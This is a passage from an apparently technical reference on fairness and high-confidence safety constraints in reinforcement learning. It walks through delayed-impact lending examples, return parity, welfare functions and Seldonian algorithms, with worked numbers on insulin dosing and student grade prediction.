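With two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁶, before allowing for the number of states or the precision required. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound, but they proved that every algorithm satisfying approximate-action fairness has the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ). In a hospital, Fair-E3 would also give patients poor treatments as often as good ones until it could distinguish between the treatments.

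Excusing unfair choices during learning could reduce this drawback. Jabbari and colleagues object that the algorithm could then badly mistreat the people it learns from, especially if it never stops learning. They also doubt that one can excuse even a small fraction of decisions without permitting discrimination against an equally small population.

### What the rule still permits

The rule offers only weak protection, despite its drawbacks. It forbids favouring a worse option but does not require favouring a better one. The clinic could give the appointment to group B whenever B would gain more, and toss a coin whenever A would gain more. If each case arises half the time, group B gets 75% of the appointments. Jabbari and colleagues call this "conditional discrimination" and describe their definition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

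A deeper problem is that Q* measures "value" by whatever the designer chose to reward. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, the reward is the firm's productivity. A hospital might reward bed-days saved. Suppose each follow-up call saves three bed-days in group B and two in group A, but calls prevent more disability in group A. The rule then allows the hospital to call only group B and forbids it to favour group A.

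Basing the reward on patients' health would fix that example, but it would not settle whether a difference in value justifies a difference in treatment. Calls may help group A less because its members live far from a pharmacy. In that case, the rule lets the hospital give them lower priority because of a disadvantage they did not choose.

### How equal approval can cause harm

Decisions also change the people they affect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether common fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect once those changes count. Their main example is a bank that lends according to credit scores. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses them. The average change in a group's score is:

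Δμ = sum over scores of (share of the group with that score) × (probability of a loan) × (expected change in score)

If Δμ is negative, the policy causes *active harm*. If Δμ is positive but lower than it would be if the bank only maximised profit, the policy causes *relative harm*.

Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, while a borrower's score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after a default. These invented figures describe two groups, of which A is the disadvantaged one:

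| Score band | Chance of repaying | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in borrower's score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | +0.75 | +42.5 | 10% | 70% |
| Middle | 75% | −0.25 | +12.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Low | 40% | −2.00 | −40 | 70% | 10% |

There are 100 people in group A and 900 in group B. A bank that maximises profit lends only to the high band, which is 10% of group A and 70% of group B. Under *demographic parity*, it must approve both groups at the same rate. Group B's 630 good borrowers are too profitable to turn away, so the bank raises group A's approval rate to 70%, which includes lending to 40 people in the low band, most of whom default.

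| Lending rule | Share of A approved | Change in A's average score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10% | +4.25 | 480 |
| Equal approval rates | 70% | −9.25 | 395 |
| Equal approval among those who would repay | 71% | −9.6 | 393 |
| Best for group A | 30% | +6.75 | 475 |

The third rule is *equality of opportunity*, which requires equal true positive rates, meaning that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. In this example it does slightly more damage than demographic parity, but with other figures it can do less. Liu and colleagues proved that either rule can raise, lower or preserve the disadvantaged group's average score.

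The bank's choice depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. If group A made up more than about 27% of this population, the bank would instead approve 30% of each group. That is the best rate for A, but more than half of group B's good borrowers would then lose their loans.

Maximising profit does no active harm in this example because the bank breaks even only when the chance of repayment is 80%, while a borrower's expected score rises whenever that chance is above 67%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's threshold is the higher of the two, and their proof that an unconstrained bank never causes active harm depends on this assumption. Fairness rules that push the bank to lend more to group A are more likely to help when it underestimates A's chance of repayment, because maximising profit then gives A too few loans.

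Liu and colleagues also suggest an alternative in which the bank maximises the improvement in group A's scores while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example, the bank gives up 5 units of profit, compared with 85 under equal approval, and group A does better. But the bank has to know how loans affect borrowers, which a rule about approval rates doesn't require. The basic model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. An untreated patient may get worse, so a medical version would need to include the effect of refusal, which Liu and colleagues show how to add. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) turns such delayed effects into constraints on a classifier.

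### Effects over many rounds

Liu and colleagues modelled a single round of decisions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied longer sequences using the ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulators. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the simulators cover lending, college admissions, vaccine allocation and the monitoring of sites for incidents.

The lending results depend on the simulator and the measure. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that D'Amour's group found long-term harm to the disadvantaged group under equality of opportunity but not under profit maximisation. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) tested both rules on a lending problem from the same benchmark. The final gap between the groups' credit scores was 2.71 under equality of opportunity and 3.08 under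 profit maximisation. Both findings can be right, because the gap can shrink while the disadvantaged group's scores fall.

Palit and colleagues built their own simulator, in which 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on real income data, respond to the lender. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently received loans. The final wealth gap between men and women was about 1,180 with a lender trained only for profit and almost as large, about 1,090, with one trained for equality of opportunity. The second lender soon equalised its approval rates, after which the constraint had no further effect. But men, who started wealthier, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, and between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan under the equal-opportunity objectives.

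Penalising the wealth gap directly reduced it to about 47, while the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit. This is good evidence that equal approval rates among applicants can miss people who have given up applying. It is weaker evidence for generous lending, because a default in this simulator costs the borrower nothing. Excess loans therefore can't do the damage they do in Liu and colleagues' model.

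A gap in outcomes between groups can have several causes. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) compares how much each group's qualifications improve and divides the difference into the policy's direct impact, its delayed impact and a spurious effect. A designer who knows the size of each part can tell whether to change the present decisions or their later consequences.

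### Equal returns

Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, compare the groups' results over the whole sequence. Under *return parity*, the expected returns of groups A and B differ by no more than a tolerance ε:

|J_A(π_A) − J_B(π_B)| ≤ ε

The groups may start in different conditions, respond differently to the same action and follow different policies. Some gaps between groups remain under any policy. In one example, there are two states with no way to move between them, and only one gives any reward. If group B starts in the state with the reward and group A starts in the other, the gap is the same under every policy. An untreatable disease that is more common in one group could have a similar effect.

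Chi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ (difference in rewards + R × difference in policies + difference in states visited) / (1 − γ)

R is the largest possible reward. The difference in rewards is the most the groups' rewards can differ in the same situation. The difference in policies measures how differently the two policies act in the same states. The last term compares how much time the groups spend in each state, with more weight on early steps.

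Suppose everyone uses the same insulin formula and the same reward function, but people in group A more often reach mealtimes with high glucose because they can't afford regular test strips. The first two terms are then zero, and the whole gap comes from the difference in states visited. Changing the insulin formula or providing free test strips might narrow it. Small terms guarantee a small gap, but because the bound is only an upper one, the gap can also be small when the terms are large.

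Their algorithm targets the last term by learning similar representations of the two groups' states for the policy to use. They tested it on simulated recommender systems built from film and book ratings, with groups defined by age or gender. Stronger alignment between the groups often reduced the gap in satisfaction but also lowered the overall return. An added danger in medicine is that the algorithm might learn to hide a difference between groups that should change the treatment.

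### Levelling down and other ways to rank policies

A policy can also achieve parity by harming the better-off group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Suppose the best treatment gives group A a return of 6 and group B a return of 10, and neither group's treatment affects the other. If the parity limit ε is 1, the policy that maximises average return within it leaves A at 6 and reduces B to 7. This result follows from the limit itself, because A's return cannot rise above 6 and lowering B's is the only way to narrow the gap.

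When groups share a resource, one group's loss may be another's gain. Imagine a clinic that divides its nurses' time between two groups of equal size and can choose among five policies:

| Policy | Return for A | Return for B | Average | Gap | Gini welfare | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 18 | 9.5 | 17 | 7.8 | 18 |
| W | 4 | 14 | 9.0 | 10 | 8.0 | 56 |
| X | 6 | 10 | 8.0 | 4 | 7.6 | 60 |
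| Y | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 56 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 16 |

The last two columns are *welfare functions*, which combine the groups' returns into one score. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys these and other definitions. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The table uses weights of 0.6 for the lower return and 0.4 for the higher. Putting all the weight on the lower return gives the *max-min* rule, which depends only on the worst-off group's return. Nash welfare multiplies the returns together.

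Each criterion favors a different policy. V has the highest average, W the highest Gini welfare, X the highest Nash welfare, and Y the best outcome for the worst-off group. Only Z has exact parity, but both groups do better under X or Y than under Z. Group B is 10 points worse off under Z than under W, and group A is no better off.

Requiring exact equality causes much of the damage. If the clinic maximises the average return with a tolerance of 1 instead of 0, it chooses Y, and the average rises from 4 to 7.5. With a tolerance of 4 it chooses X, and with a tolerance of 10 it chooses W. The tolerance ε can therefore matter as much as the fairness definition.

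Reuel and Ma describe an efficiency principle behind many welfare functions: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it should rank higher. Nash welfare and any Gini function with positive weights therefore rule out Z. The max-min rule also ranks Y above Z, but it ranks Z and W equally because the worst-off group gets 4 under both. It needs a tie-breaking rule to avoid a pointless loss to group B.

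Welfare functions also have weaknesses. The Gini weights used here favour W, which gives group B more than three times as much as group A. A designer who finds that unacceptable can raise the weight on the lower return, but has to decide by how much. Nash welfare depends on the choice of zero point. Adding 10 to every return in the table leaves the differences between patients unchanged, but moves W ahead of X, by 336 to 320. The insulin reward described earlier is never positive, so Nash welfare would be meaningless there without a new zero point.

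Palit and colleagues compared some of these objectives in their lending simulator. Under the max-min objective, which maximises the poorer group's wealth, women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's and the gap was about 3,080, compared with 47 when the objective penalised the gap. They explain that the max-min objective ignores the better-off group's wealth, so it does not reward the algorithm for balancing the two. But the max-min rule comes within a point of equality in the clinic example, so how well it controls the gap depends on which outcomes are possible.

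*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) treats the decision-maker's gain, each group's gain and the difference between groups as separate objectives. This matters in lending, where a default costs the bank and the borrower different amounts. It also addresses levelling down, because the algorithm is rewarded for improving each group's outcomes as well as for closing the gap. With suitable parameters, the method is guaranteed not to lower any group's qualifications to achieve equality.

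The user still has to choose those parameters, which raises the same problem as choosing a penalty weight. If the clinic scores each policy by its average return minus a weight times the gap, it will choose Y for any weight between about 0.17 and 3.5 and Z for any higher weight.

All these measures average over the people in a group, so they can miss unfairness to individuals. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) tested group and individual definitions in simulated hiring and fraud detection and found that a policy can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Its method computes several policies with different trade-offs between performance and fairness, and the people responsible choose among them. At the clinic, they would see all five policies before deciding how much inequality to accept.

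### Fairness at every step and during learning

Return parity allows a policy to neglect group A for months as long as it makes up the loss later. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead requires parity at every step. Depending on the version, the two groups must have equal approval rates at each step either overall or among their qualified members.

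Equal decisions can still produce unequal returns. Suppose half of each group gets an appointment at each of eight steps, and an appointment is worth 2 points to patients in group B but 1 point to those in group A. The average return is 8 in group B and 4 in group A. Deng and colleagues accept that stepwise parity does not solve the problem of delayed impact, which they attribute to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the groups' well-being.

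The algorithm's loss of reward and its average violation of parity both provably shrink towards zero as it learns. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the violation falls with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. In a lending simulation based on the credit scores of white and Black Americans, the algorithm came closer to parity than a penalty method did at the same level of reward. However, the proof assumes that any state can follow any other, which can't be true of a treatment problem in which patients may die.

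People treated early in learning may therefore experience more unfairness than those treated later. The algorithm in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the difference between the groups' returns within the tolerance in every episode, with high probability. Its average loss compared with the best fair policy still shrinks towards zero.

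*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same technique and explains how it works. For each policy, the algorithm subtracts a low estimate of one group's return from a high estimate of the other's, and it considers only policies for which this worst-case gap is within ε. Suppose a policy's estimated return is 6 for group B and 5.5 for group A, each uncertain by 1 point, and ε is 1. The worst-case gap is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so the policy fails. Once more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, the gap falls to 6.2 − 5.3 = 0.9 and the policy passes. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this reduction takes 25 times as much data.

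To collect those data, the algorithm needs a starting policy that is already fair, with a known gap strictly smaller than ε. Having such a policy and limiting average returns instead of every choice explain much of the difference from the exponential times for Jabbari and colleagues' rule. A hospital may have no such policy if its current practice already serves one group worse. Starting close to the limit also slows learning. With ε at 1, the main term in Song and colleagues' bound on lost return is ten times as large for a starting gap of 0.95 as for one of 0.5.

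It may be possible to improve fairness by changing the learning algorithm's inputs rather than the algorithm itself. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how differently two states behave under a given policy. This distance is the difference in the states' immediate rewards plus γ times the distance between the states that follow. They proved that it is at least as large as the difference in long-term value between members of different groups, so reducing this distance between groups limits the gap in their returns.

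The method adds a group-specific correction to the learner's reward and can also adjust the credit scores the learner observes. An ordinary algorithm then learns from the altered rewards and scores, while real repayment rates stay the same. Without these changes, the algorithm gave loans to 95% of the people in group B who would have repaid but only 42% of those in group A. With them, it gave loans to nearly all such people in both groups. The credit gap fell from 3.02 to 2.24, and the bank's return fell by about 7%. The smaller credit gap is the stronger result, because a bank that approved everyone would also reach all the people who would repay.

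Changing the reward alone worked about as well in this test. A regulator could therefore try to make fair behaviour profitable without redesigning a bank's algorithm. For medical decisions, changing the reward also seems safer than changing the observations, because a policy given an altered blood test result may choose the wrong dose.

Equalising one outcome between groups may not equalise another. Song and colleagues tested this in a simulated river with seven positions, where two groups faced different currents. One task rewarded reaching the far end and the other rewarded passing a point on the way. An algorithm that satisfied parity on the first task violated it substantially on the second, even though both required swimming in the same direction. Their own algorithm, which limits the gap between groups on every task at once, avoided significant violations on both. A hospital that equalised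 blood pressure control between two groups would have to check separately whether it had equalised strokes or deaths.

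## Seldonian algorithms: limiting the probability of a harmful policy

A hospital that has decided how to measure harm or unfairness, and how much of it to allow, still has to learn its policy from a limited set of records. Another year's records might lead the same algorithm to a different policy, so the hospital also needs to know how likely the algorithm is to return one that breaks the limit. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas and colleagues let the user cap that probability, and they call an algorithm *Seldonian* if it respects the cap.

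Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas explains in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that the laws governing Asimov's robots require certainty that no human will come to harm. The robots can't act because they can never be certain, and Seldon uses probabilities instead.

### A limit on how often the algorithm fails

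The requirement is:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The learning algorithm a learns from the full set of records D and returns the policy a(D). The user chooses a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, where a value at or below zero is acceptable. For insulin, g could be the average amount of low blood sugar under the new policy minus the amount under the present one. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a policy for which g is above zero.

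Only the data are random. A particular policy either makes low blood sugar more common or it doesn't, so Thomas and colleagues consider it meaningless to say that the policy has a 95% probability of being safe. Their guarantee applies to repeated use of the algorithm. If someone drew 1,000 datasets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each with δ set to 0.05, at most about 50 runs should return an unacceptable policy.

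The function g can include a probability of its own, which is easy to confuse with δ. A user might want a tumour classifier to call at most 0.1% of malignant tumours benign, and set δ at 0.05. This δ limits to 5% the chance that unlucky training data produce a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours.

The Seldonian requirement applies to whatever the algorithm returns, however many policies it considered. Requiring 95% confidence in each policy separately would not be enough, because an algorithm that tests many bad policies can easily pass one by luck.

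### What the user has to know

Setting a penalty, or listing the permitted policies, requires a user to know in advance how much harm each policy causes. Thomas and colleagues want to move this burden to the person who designs the algorithm. They write the designer's task as a search over algorithms:

maximise f(a) subject to Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f(a) measures how useful the algorithm is, for instance by the expected return of the policies it produces. Finding the best algorithm is usually intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm only has to satisfy the constraint while trying to do well on f. The designer must also make it work for a broad class of functions g, without knowing which harm a future user will choose to limit.

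The user then only needs to recognise the harm. A diabetes specialist can look at past glucose readings and mark the days with a dangerous low, without knowing which insulin settings cause such lows. Each marked day scores 1 and every other day scores 0, and g is the expected score under the new policy minus the expected score under the current one.

The user can enter a fairness constraint as a formula. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the difference between men's and women's false negative rates. According to UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on these methods, the algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each rate and combines them into an interval for the difference. If the men's interval is 0.10 to 0.16 and the women's is 0.12 to 0.18, the interval for the difference is −0.08 to 0.04, so the absolute difference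 is at most 0.08, which is within the limit.

This division of labour leaves the hardest ethical choices to the user, who must decide what counts as harm, how much harm is tolerable and how small δ should be.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

The standard design follows the 2015 method for high-confidence policy improvement, but lets the user test for any measurable harm, not only a fall in return. Thomas and colleagues again use a fifth of the records to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. A candidate chosen from too little data will be poor, and even a good one will fail the test if too little data is left for testing. The best split is still an open question.

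The algorithm uses the smaller set to find one candidate, the policy with the best estimated performance among those predicted to pass the test. To predict whether a policy will pass, it takes the harm estimated from the smaller set and adds a margin based on the number of records in the larger one. It doubles this margin because a search tends to favour policies that look good by luck. Researchers at UMass Amherst call the doubling a "hack" and would like a more principled method.

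The *safety test* then uses the larger set to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns *No Solution Found* (NSF), and current practice continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same steps to limit the expected harmfulness of a language model's responses.

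A Seldonian algorithm may return "No Solution Found" (NSF) because it has too little data or because the user has asked for something impossible, such as two definitions of fairness that no policy can satisfy together. The basic algorithm doesn't report which reason applies. An algorithm that always returned NSF would technically be Seldonian, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful.

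### A safety test in numbers

Suppose each held-out day gives an estimate of how much the candidate would change harm on that day. The estimates lie between −1 and 1, and their average is −0.08. The candidate seems to reduce harm, but it may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the textbook bound on return described earlier, adds a margin for luck:

upper bound on g = average + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

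Here n is the number of held-out days and b is the width of the range of possible values, which is 2. With δ at 0.05, the results are:

| Test | Held-out days | Margin | Upper bound on g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 400 | 0.122 | +0.042 | NSF |
| Hoeffding | 1,600 | 0.061 | −0.019 | Candidate |
| t-test, standard deviation 0.4 | 400 | 0.033 | −0.047 | Candidate |

With 400 days, Hoeffding's bound can't rule out that the candidate increases harm, so the algorithm returns NSF even though the candidate is probably an improvement. Increasing the data to 1,600 days halves the margin, and the candidate passes. If the average stayed at −0.08, the candidate would need at least 937 days to pass. A stricter δ requires much less extra data than a narrower margin. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 54% more data for the same margin.

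Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the values are distributed within their range, so it must allow for very unfavourable cases. A t-test uses the spread in the data and treats the average as normally distributed, so it would pass this candidate with only about 70 days. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee depends on an assumption like this, which is reasonable but not exactly true.

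Quasi-Seldonian algorithms can need far less data. In their simulated hiring task, the Seldonian algorithm needed records of around 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not. The quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000, and its failure rate was still below the permitted 5%. They point out that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, including in high-risk medical research.

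But the assumption can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a candidate lowers harm by 0.0005 on 999 days in 1,000 and causes a severe episode, scored 1, on the other. It increases harm on average, but there is a 67% chance that 400 held-out days include no severe episode. In that case, every day in the data shows the same small improvement, and the candidate passes the t-test. The chance of error is therefore 67%, although the user asked for 5%. With Hoeffding's bound, the algorithm would return NSF. Thomas and colleagues say that researchers should clearly state the assumptions behind a quasi-Seldonian algorithm because users may not know about them.

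### Why the test needs fresh data

These margins are valid only if the held-out days played no part in choosing the candidate. Suppose an algorithm searches through 1,000 policies, each of which raises harm by 0.02 per day, and their estimation errors are independent. With 400 days and a standard deviation of 0.4, the policy with the lowest estimated harm will typically appear to lower harm by about 0.045. A t-test on the same 400 days would give an upper bound of −0.012, so the policy would pass. On 400 fresh days, it would have only a 0.4% chance of passing.

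Even with fresh data, δ limits only the probability that a run returns a harmful policy, and the share of returned policies that are harmful can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the algorithm with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them, the candidate is slightly harmful and has a 5% chance of passing, so about 45 harmful policies are returned. In the other 100, the candidate is beneficial and has a 50% chance of passing, so about 50 beneficial policies are returned. Only 4.5% of runs return a harmful policy, which is within the guarantee, but almost half of the returned policies are harmful. Because the guarantee counts NSF as a safe result, it does not imply that a returned policy is 95% likely to be safe. That probability also depends on how often the algorithm proposes harmful candidates.

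### How importance weights widen the margin

One can test a candidate that predicts grades or diagnoses by counting its errors on the held-out records. A treatment policy is harder to test because doses other than those given would have led to different glucose readings. Seldonian reinforcement learning therefore relies on off-policy evaluation, usually with the importance weights described earlier.

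Suppose the old policy draws a patient's insulin settings each morning from a wide range, with every value equally likely, and the candidate draws them from one quarter of that range. A recorded day with settings inside the quarter gets a weight of 4, and any other day gets a weight of 0. If each day's harm is between 0 and 1, the estimated change in harm on a day (weighted harm minus recorded harm) can be anywhere from −1 to 3. Drawing new settings at each of three meals widens this to −1 to 63, because the weights can multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

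| How the estimate is made | Width of range, b | Hoeffding margin with 1,600 days | Days needed to pass with an average of −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 2 | 0.061 | 937 |
| Settings drawn once a day | 4 | 0.122 | 3,745 |
| Settings drawn at each of three meals | 64 | 1.96 | About 959,000 |

The last figure is more than 2,600 years of data for one patient. Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter, but they may still depend on the largest possible value. In the 2015 mountain car test, Thomas and colleagues found that one such bound was −129,703, even though returns could not be negative.

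### Predicting students' grades

The 2019 experiments began with prediction, where no weights are needed. In the simulated hiring task, ordinary linear regression was unfair even though the two groups were equally large and the data were unbiased. Average ability was 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each applicant's CV score was their ability plus random noise. Because of the noise, the line with the smallest squared error predicts that an applicant's ability is two thirds of their CV score. The average prediction is therefore 0.67 for group A, which is too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is too high. The gap in average error is 0.67, and more data would not reduce it.

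Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on 43,303 students in Brazil. They used scores on nine entrance exams to predict the students' average grades over their first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap in average error was 0.27 or 0.28 points. With a limit of 0.05 and δ set to 0.05, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the gap to 0.03 and always returned a solution, but its overall squared error was slightly larger.

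This result is good evidence that the limit was achievable at little cost, but it hardly tests the 95% guarantee. The experiment left out one student at a time and trained on the rest, so its 43,303 training sets were almost identical. A second experiment was a better test. It drew 250 training sets of each size and used them to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

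| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of students predicted to reach 3.0 | Smaller share at least 80% of the larger |
| Demographic parity | The same share | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students predicted to fall short | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of 0.2 |
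| Equalised odds | Both kinds of error | 0.35 |

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and every amount of data. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it far more often under at least one definition. The comparison is partly unequal because neither method was built for all five definitions, but with small training sets, both often failed even on definitions they were built for. The Seldonian classifiers sometimes gave up accuracy to stay within the limit, and with small datasets they often returned NSF.

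The limits were also fairly loose. With an allowed difference of 0.2, a classifier could underrate 10% of strong male students and 30% of strong female students. A user could choose a tighter limit, but the algorithm would need more data to show that a classifier met it.

### Simulated insulin dosing

The diabetes experiment used the insulin formula from the start of this reference, with its two personal settings, CF and CR. The patient was one of ten adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing treatment policies, and ate three meals of random sizes at random times each day. Each day the experimenters drew CR from between 8.5 and 11 and CF from between 10 and 15. Some of these settings were nearly ideal, and others caused frequent low blood sugar.

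The algorithm had the same 27 candidate ranges as the standard algorithm described earlier, each covering a quarter of the original range. Thomas and colleagues didn't split the data because these ranges were fixed in advance. They tested all 27 on the same records and, to compensate, made each test stricter by dividing δ by 28, for the 27 candidates and the present policy. This left about 0.0018 for each bound, which in large samples widens each margin by about three quarters. A range passed if the upper bound on its harm was below the lower bound on the harm from the present settings. The algorithm chose the passing range with the highest estimated return. The algorithm was quasi-Seldonian because it used t-tests.

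Drawing the settings only once a day avoided the need to multiply importance weights together. An adjustment to importance sampling removed most of the remaining difficulty. In this design, the adjusted method averages the outcomes of the recorded days whose settings fell inside the candidate range, about 25 days in every 100. The experimenters also used a model of a similar patient to reduce noise in the estimates. They did not use it to choose the doses, because the settings that worked best in the model would have caused frequent low blood sugar in the target patient.

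In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never increased low blood sugar, whereas the standard algorithm often did despite its penalty for lows. If the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's true failure rate with a given amount of data had been 1.5%, the chance of no failures in 200 trials would have been only about 5%, so the rate was very probably well below the 5% limit. With only a few days of data, however, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was safe mostly because it did not change the settings.

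The Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an improvement after a month, frequently from about 75 days, and always by about 180 days. Limiting the probability of harm caused little delay, because the standard algorithm's choices took about as long to become reliably safe. A user of the standard algorithm could not have known when its choices had become reliably safe.

When Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with other constraints and with all ten simulated adults, the observed failure rate stayed well below 5%. This is weaker evidence, because they ran only 32 trials for each combination, and a true failure rate of 9% would produce no failures in that many trials about 5% of the time. They also found that the algorithm needed more data when harm was defined only by the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL than when it was defined by a score that rose gradually as glucose fell, probably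 because most days contain few readings at or below 70.

The paper's supplement says that neither the policy nor the constraint is ready for patients. The dose formula ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, an omission that caused repeated overdoses in the precision-dosing simulations described earlier. The supplement recommends accounting for active insulin and exercise, and suggests letting the algorithm adjust the glucose target and the background insulin dose as well. Researchers would then need to repeat the simulations with the exact policy, algorithm and definition of harm they intended to use.

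Collecting the data would also carry a risk. If the patient uses the same pair of settings every day, the algorithm can't learn about others, so somebody has to vary the settings for weeks or months. In this experiment, some of the settings tried caused frequent lows. The guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so it doesn't protect the patient during data collection.

### Harms that nobody named

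A Seldonian algorithm protects only against the harms its user specifies. In the insulin experiment, the new settings reduced lows but increased the time with high glucose. Thomas and colleagues reply that they had told the algorithm to limit lows, not highs, and that a user who objects can add or change a constraint. When they limited the time above 180 mg/dL instead, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. This was correct because every range with a better return also increased that time.

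The Seldonian framework can't prevent behaviour that the user never considered. Adding more constraints helps only partly, because each is another test that a candidate policy can fail, and each has its own δ, the maximum allowed probability of violating it. With five constraints at 0.05, the chance of violating at least one could reach 25%. The user can set each δ to 0.01 or combine the constraints into one, but either choice requires more evidence.

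### Averages again

In these experiments g compares averages, so a policy can pass by removing many mild lows while adding a few severe ones. The limits on average cost described earlier have the same weakness.

A user can avoid this by counting only severe lows, but estimating how often rare events happen takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that severe lows happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, a test designed for yes-or-no outcomes requires about 3,000 days without one, while Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.5 million. Importance weights would increase both figures.

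Another approach is to limit the variance of outcomes, or the average of the worst outcomes, instead of the overall average. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) argues that in real problems users may also need to know how much outcomes would vary under a new policy. UMass Amherst lists both kinds of limit among the open problems.

Averaging over patients can also hide harm to a few of them. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in the insulin study by learning from one patient's data and giving a guarantee for that patient. This is a strength of their approach, as they say, although few patients will have months of suitable records. Individual guarantees also still allow harm to many patients in total. If 1,000 people each use the algorithm once with δ at 0.05, the guarantee allows 50 of them, on average, to receive settings that increase hypoglycemia.

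### When the future differs from the records

Like the earlier confidence bounds, the guarantee assumes that the future will resemble the records. A patient who starts exercising, gains weight or changes diet may respond differently to the same dose, and the safety test would not detect this in advance. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether bounds that tolerate such shifts could work here. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites a later Seldonian algorithm for environments that change over time.

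A clinic can run the algorithm again as new records arrive, but repeated runs increase the total risk. After k runs, the chance of having returned at least one harmful policy can be as high as kδ. With monthly runs and δ at 0.05, that chance could reach 60% within a year. To keep the yearly figure at 5%, the clinic would have to set δ at about 0.004 for each run. After an NSF, the next safety test also needs entirely new data, because testing one candidate after another on the same records makes it more likely that a harmful policy will pass by chance.

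*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that a third party has already trained. A hospital that buys dosing software, for example, could test the supplier's policy for safety and reject it if it failed, but the test would not make the policy safer.

### When present practice is the problem

The insulin constraint compares the new policy with the present one, so it permits whatever harm the patient already suffers. Thomas and colleagues deliberately used the same starting settings for all ten simulated adults, though these suited some of them badly. The algorithm could therefore return settings that caused frequent lows, provided they caused no more than before. It could also improve poor settings a lot. In another test, a worse starting range left more room for improvement, and the algorithm reduced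 both high and low glucose.

The alternative is a fixed limit. In the version that UMass Amherst describes, the algorithm has to show that the probability of an undesirable outcome is at most p, regardless of its current probability. If low blood sugar currently occurs on 10% of days and p is 2%, a policy that reduces this to 9% would pass a comparison with the current policy but fail the fixed limit.

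However, when the algorithm returns NSF, the patient still has lows on 10% of days, some of which the rejected policy would have prevented. This counts as a safe result because NSF is defined as acceptable. A user could avoid the problem by requiring only an improvement at first and tightening the limit as data accumulate, but this would involve repeated tests. Thomas and colleagues say that NSF works best where the existing policy is a satisfactory fallback. They accept that their formulation may not be viable where it is not, or where there is no existing policy and someone has to decide anyway.

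## Extending the guarantee to group fairness, several objectives and changing populations

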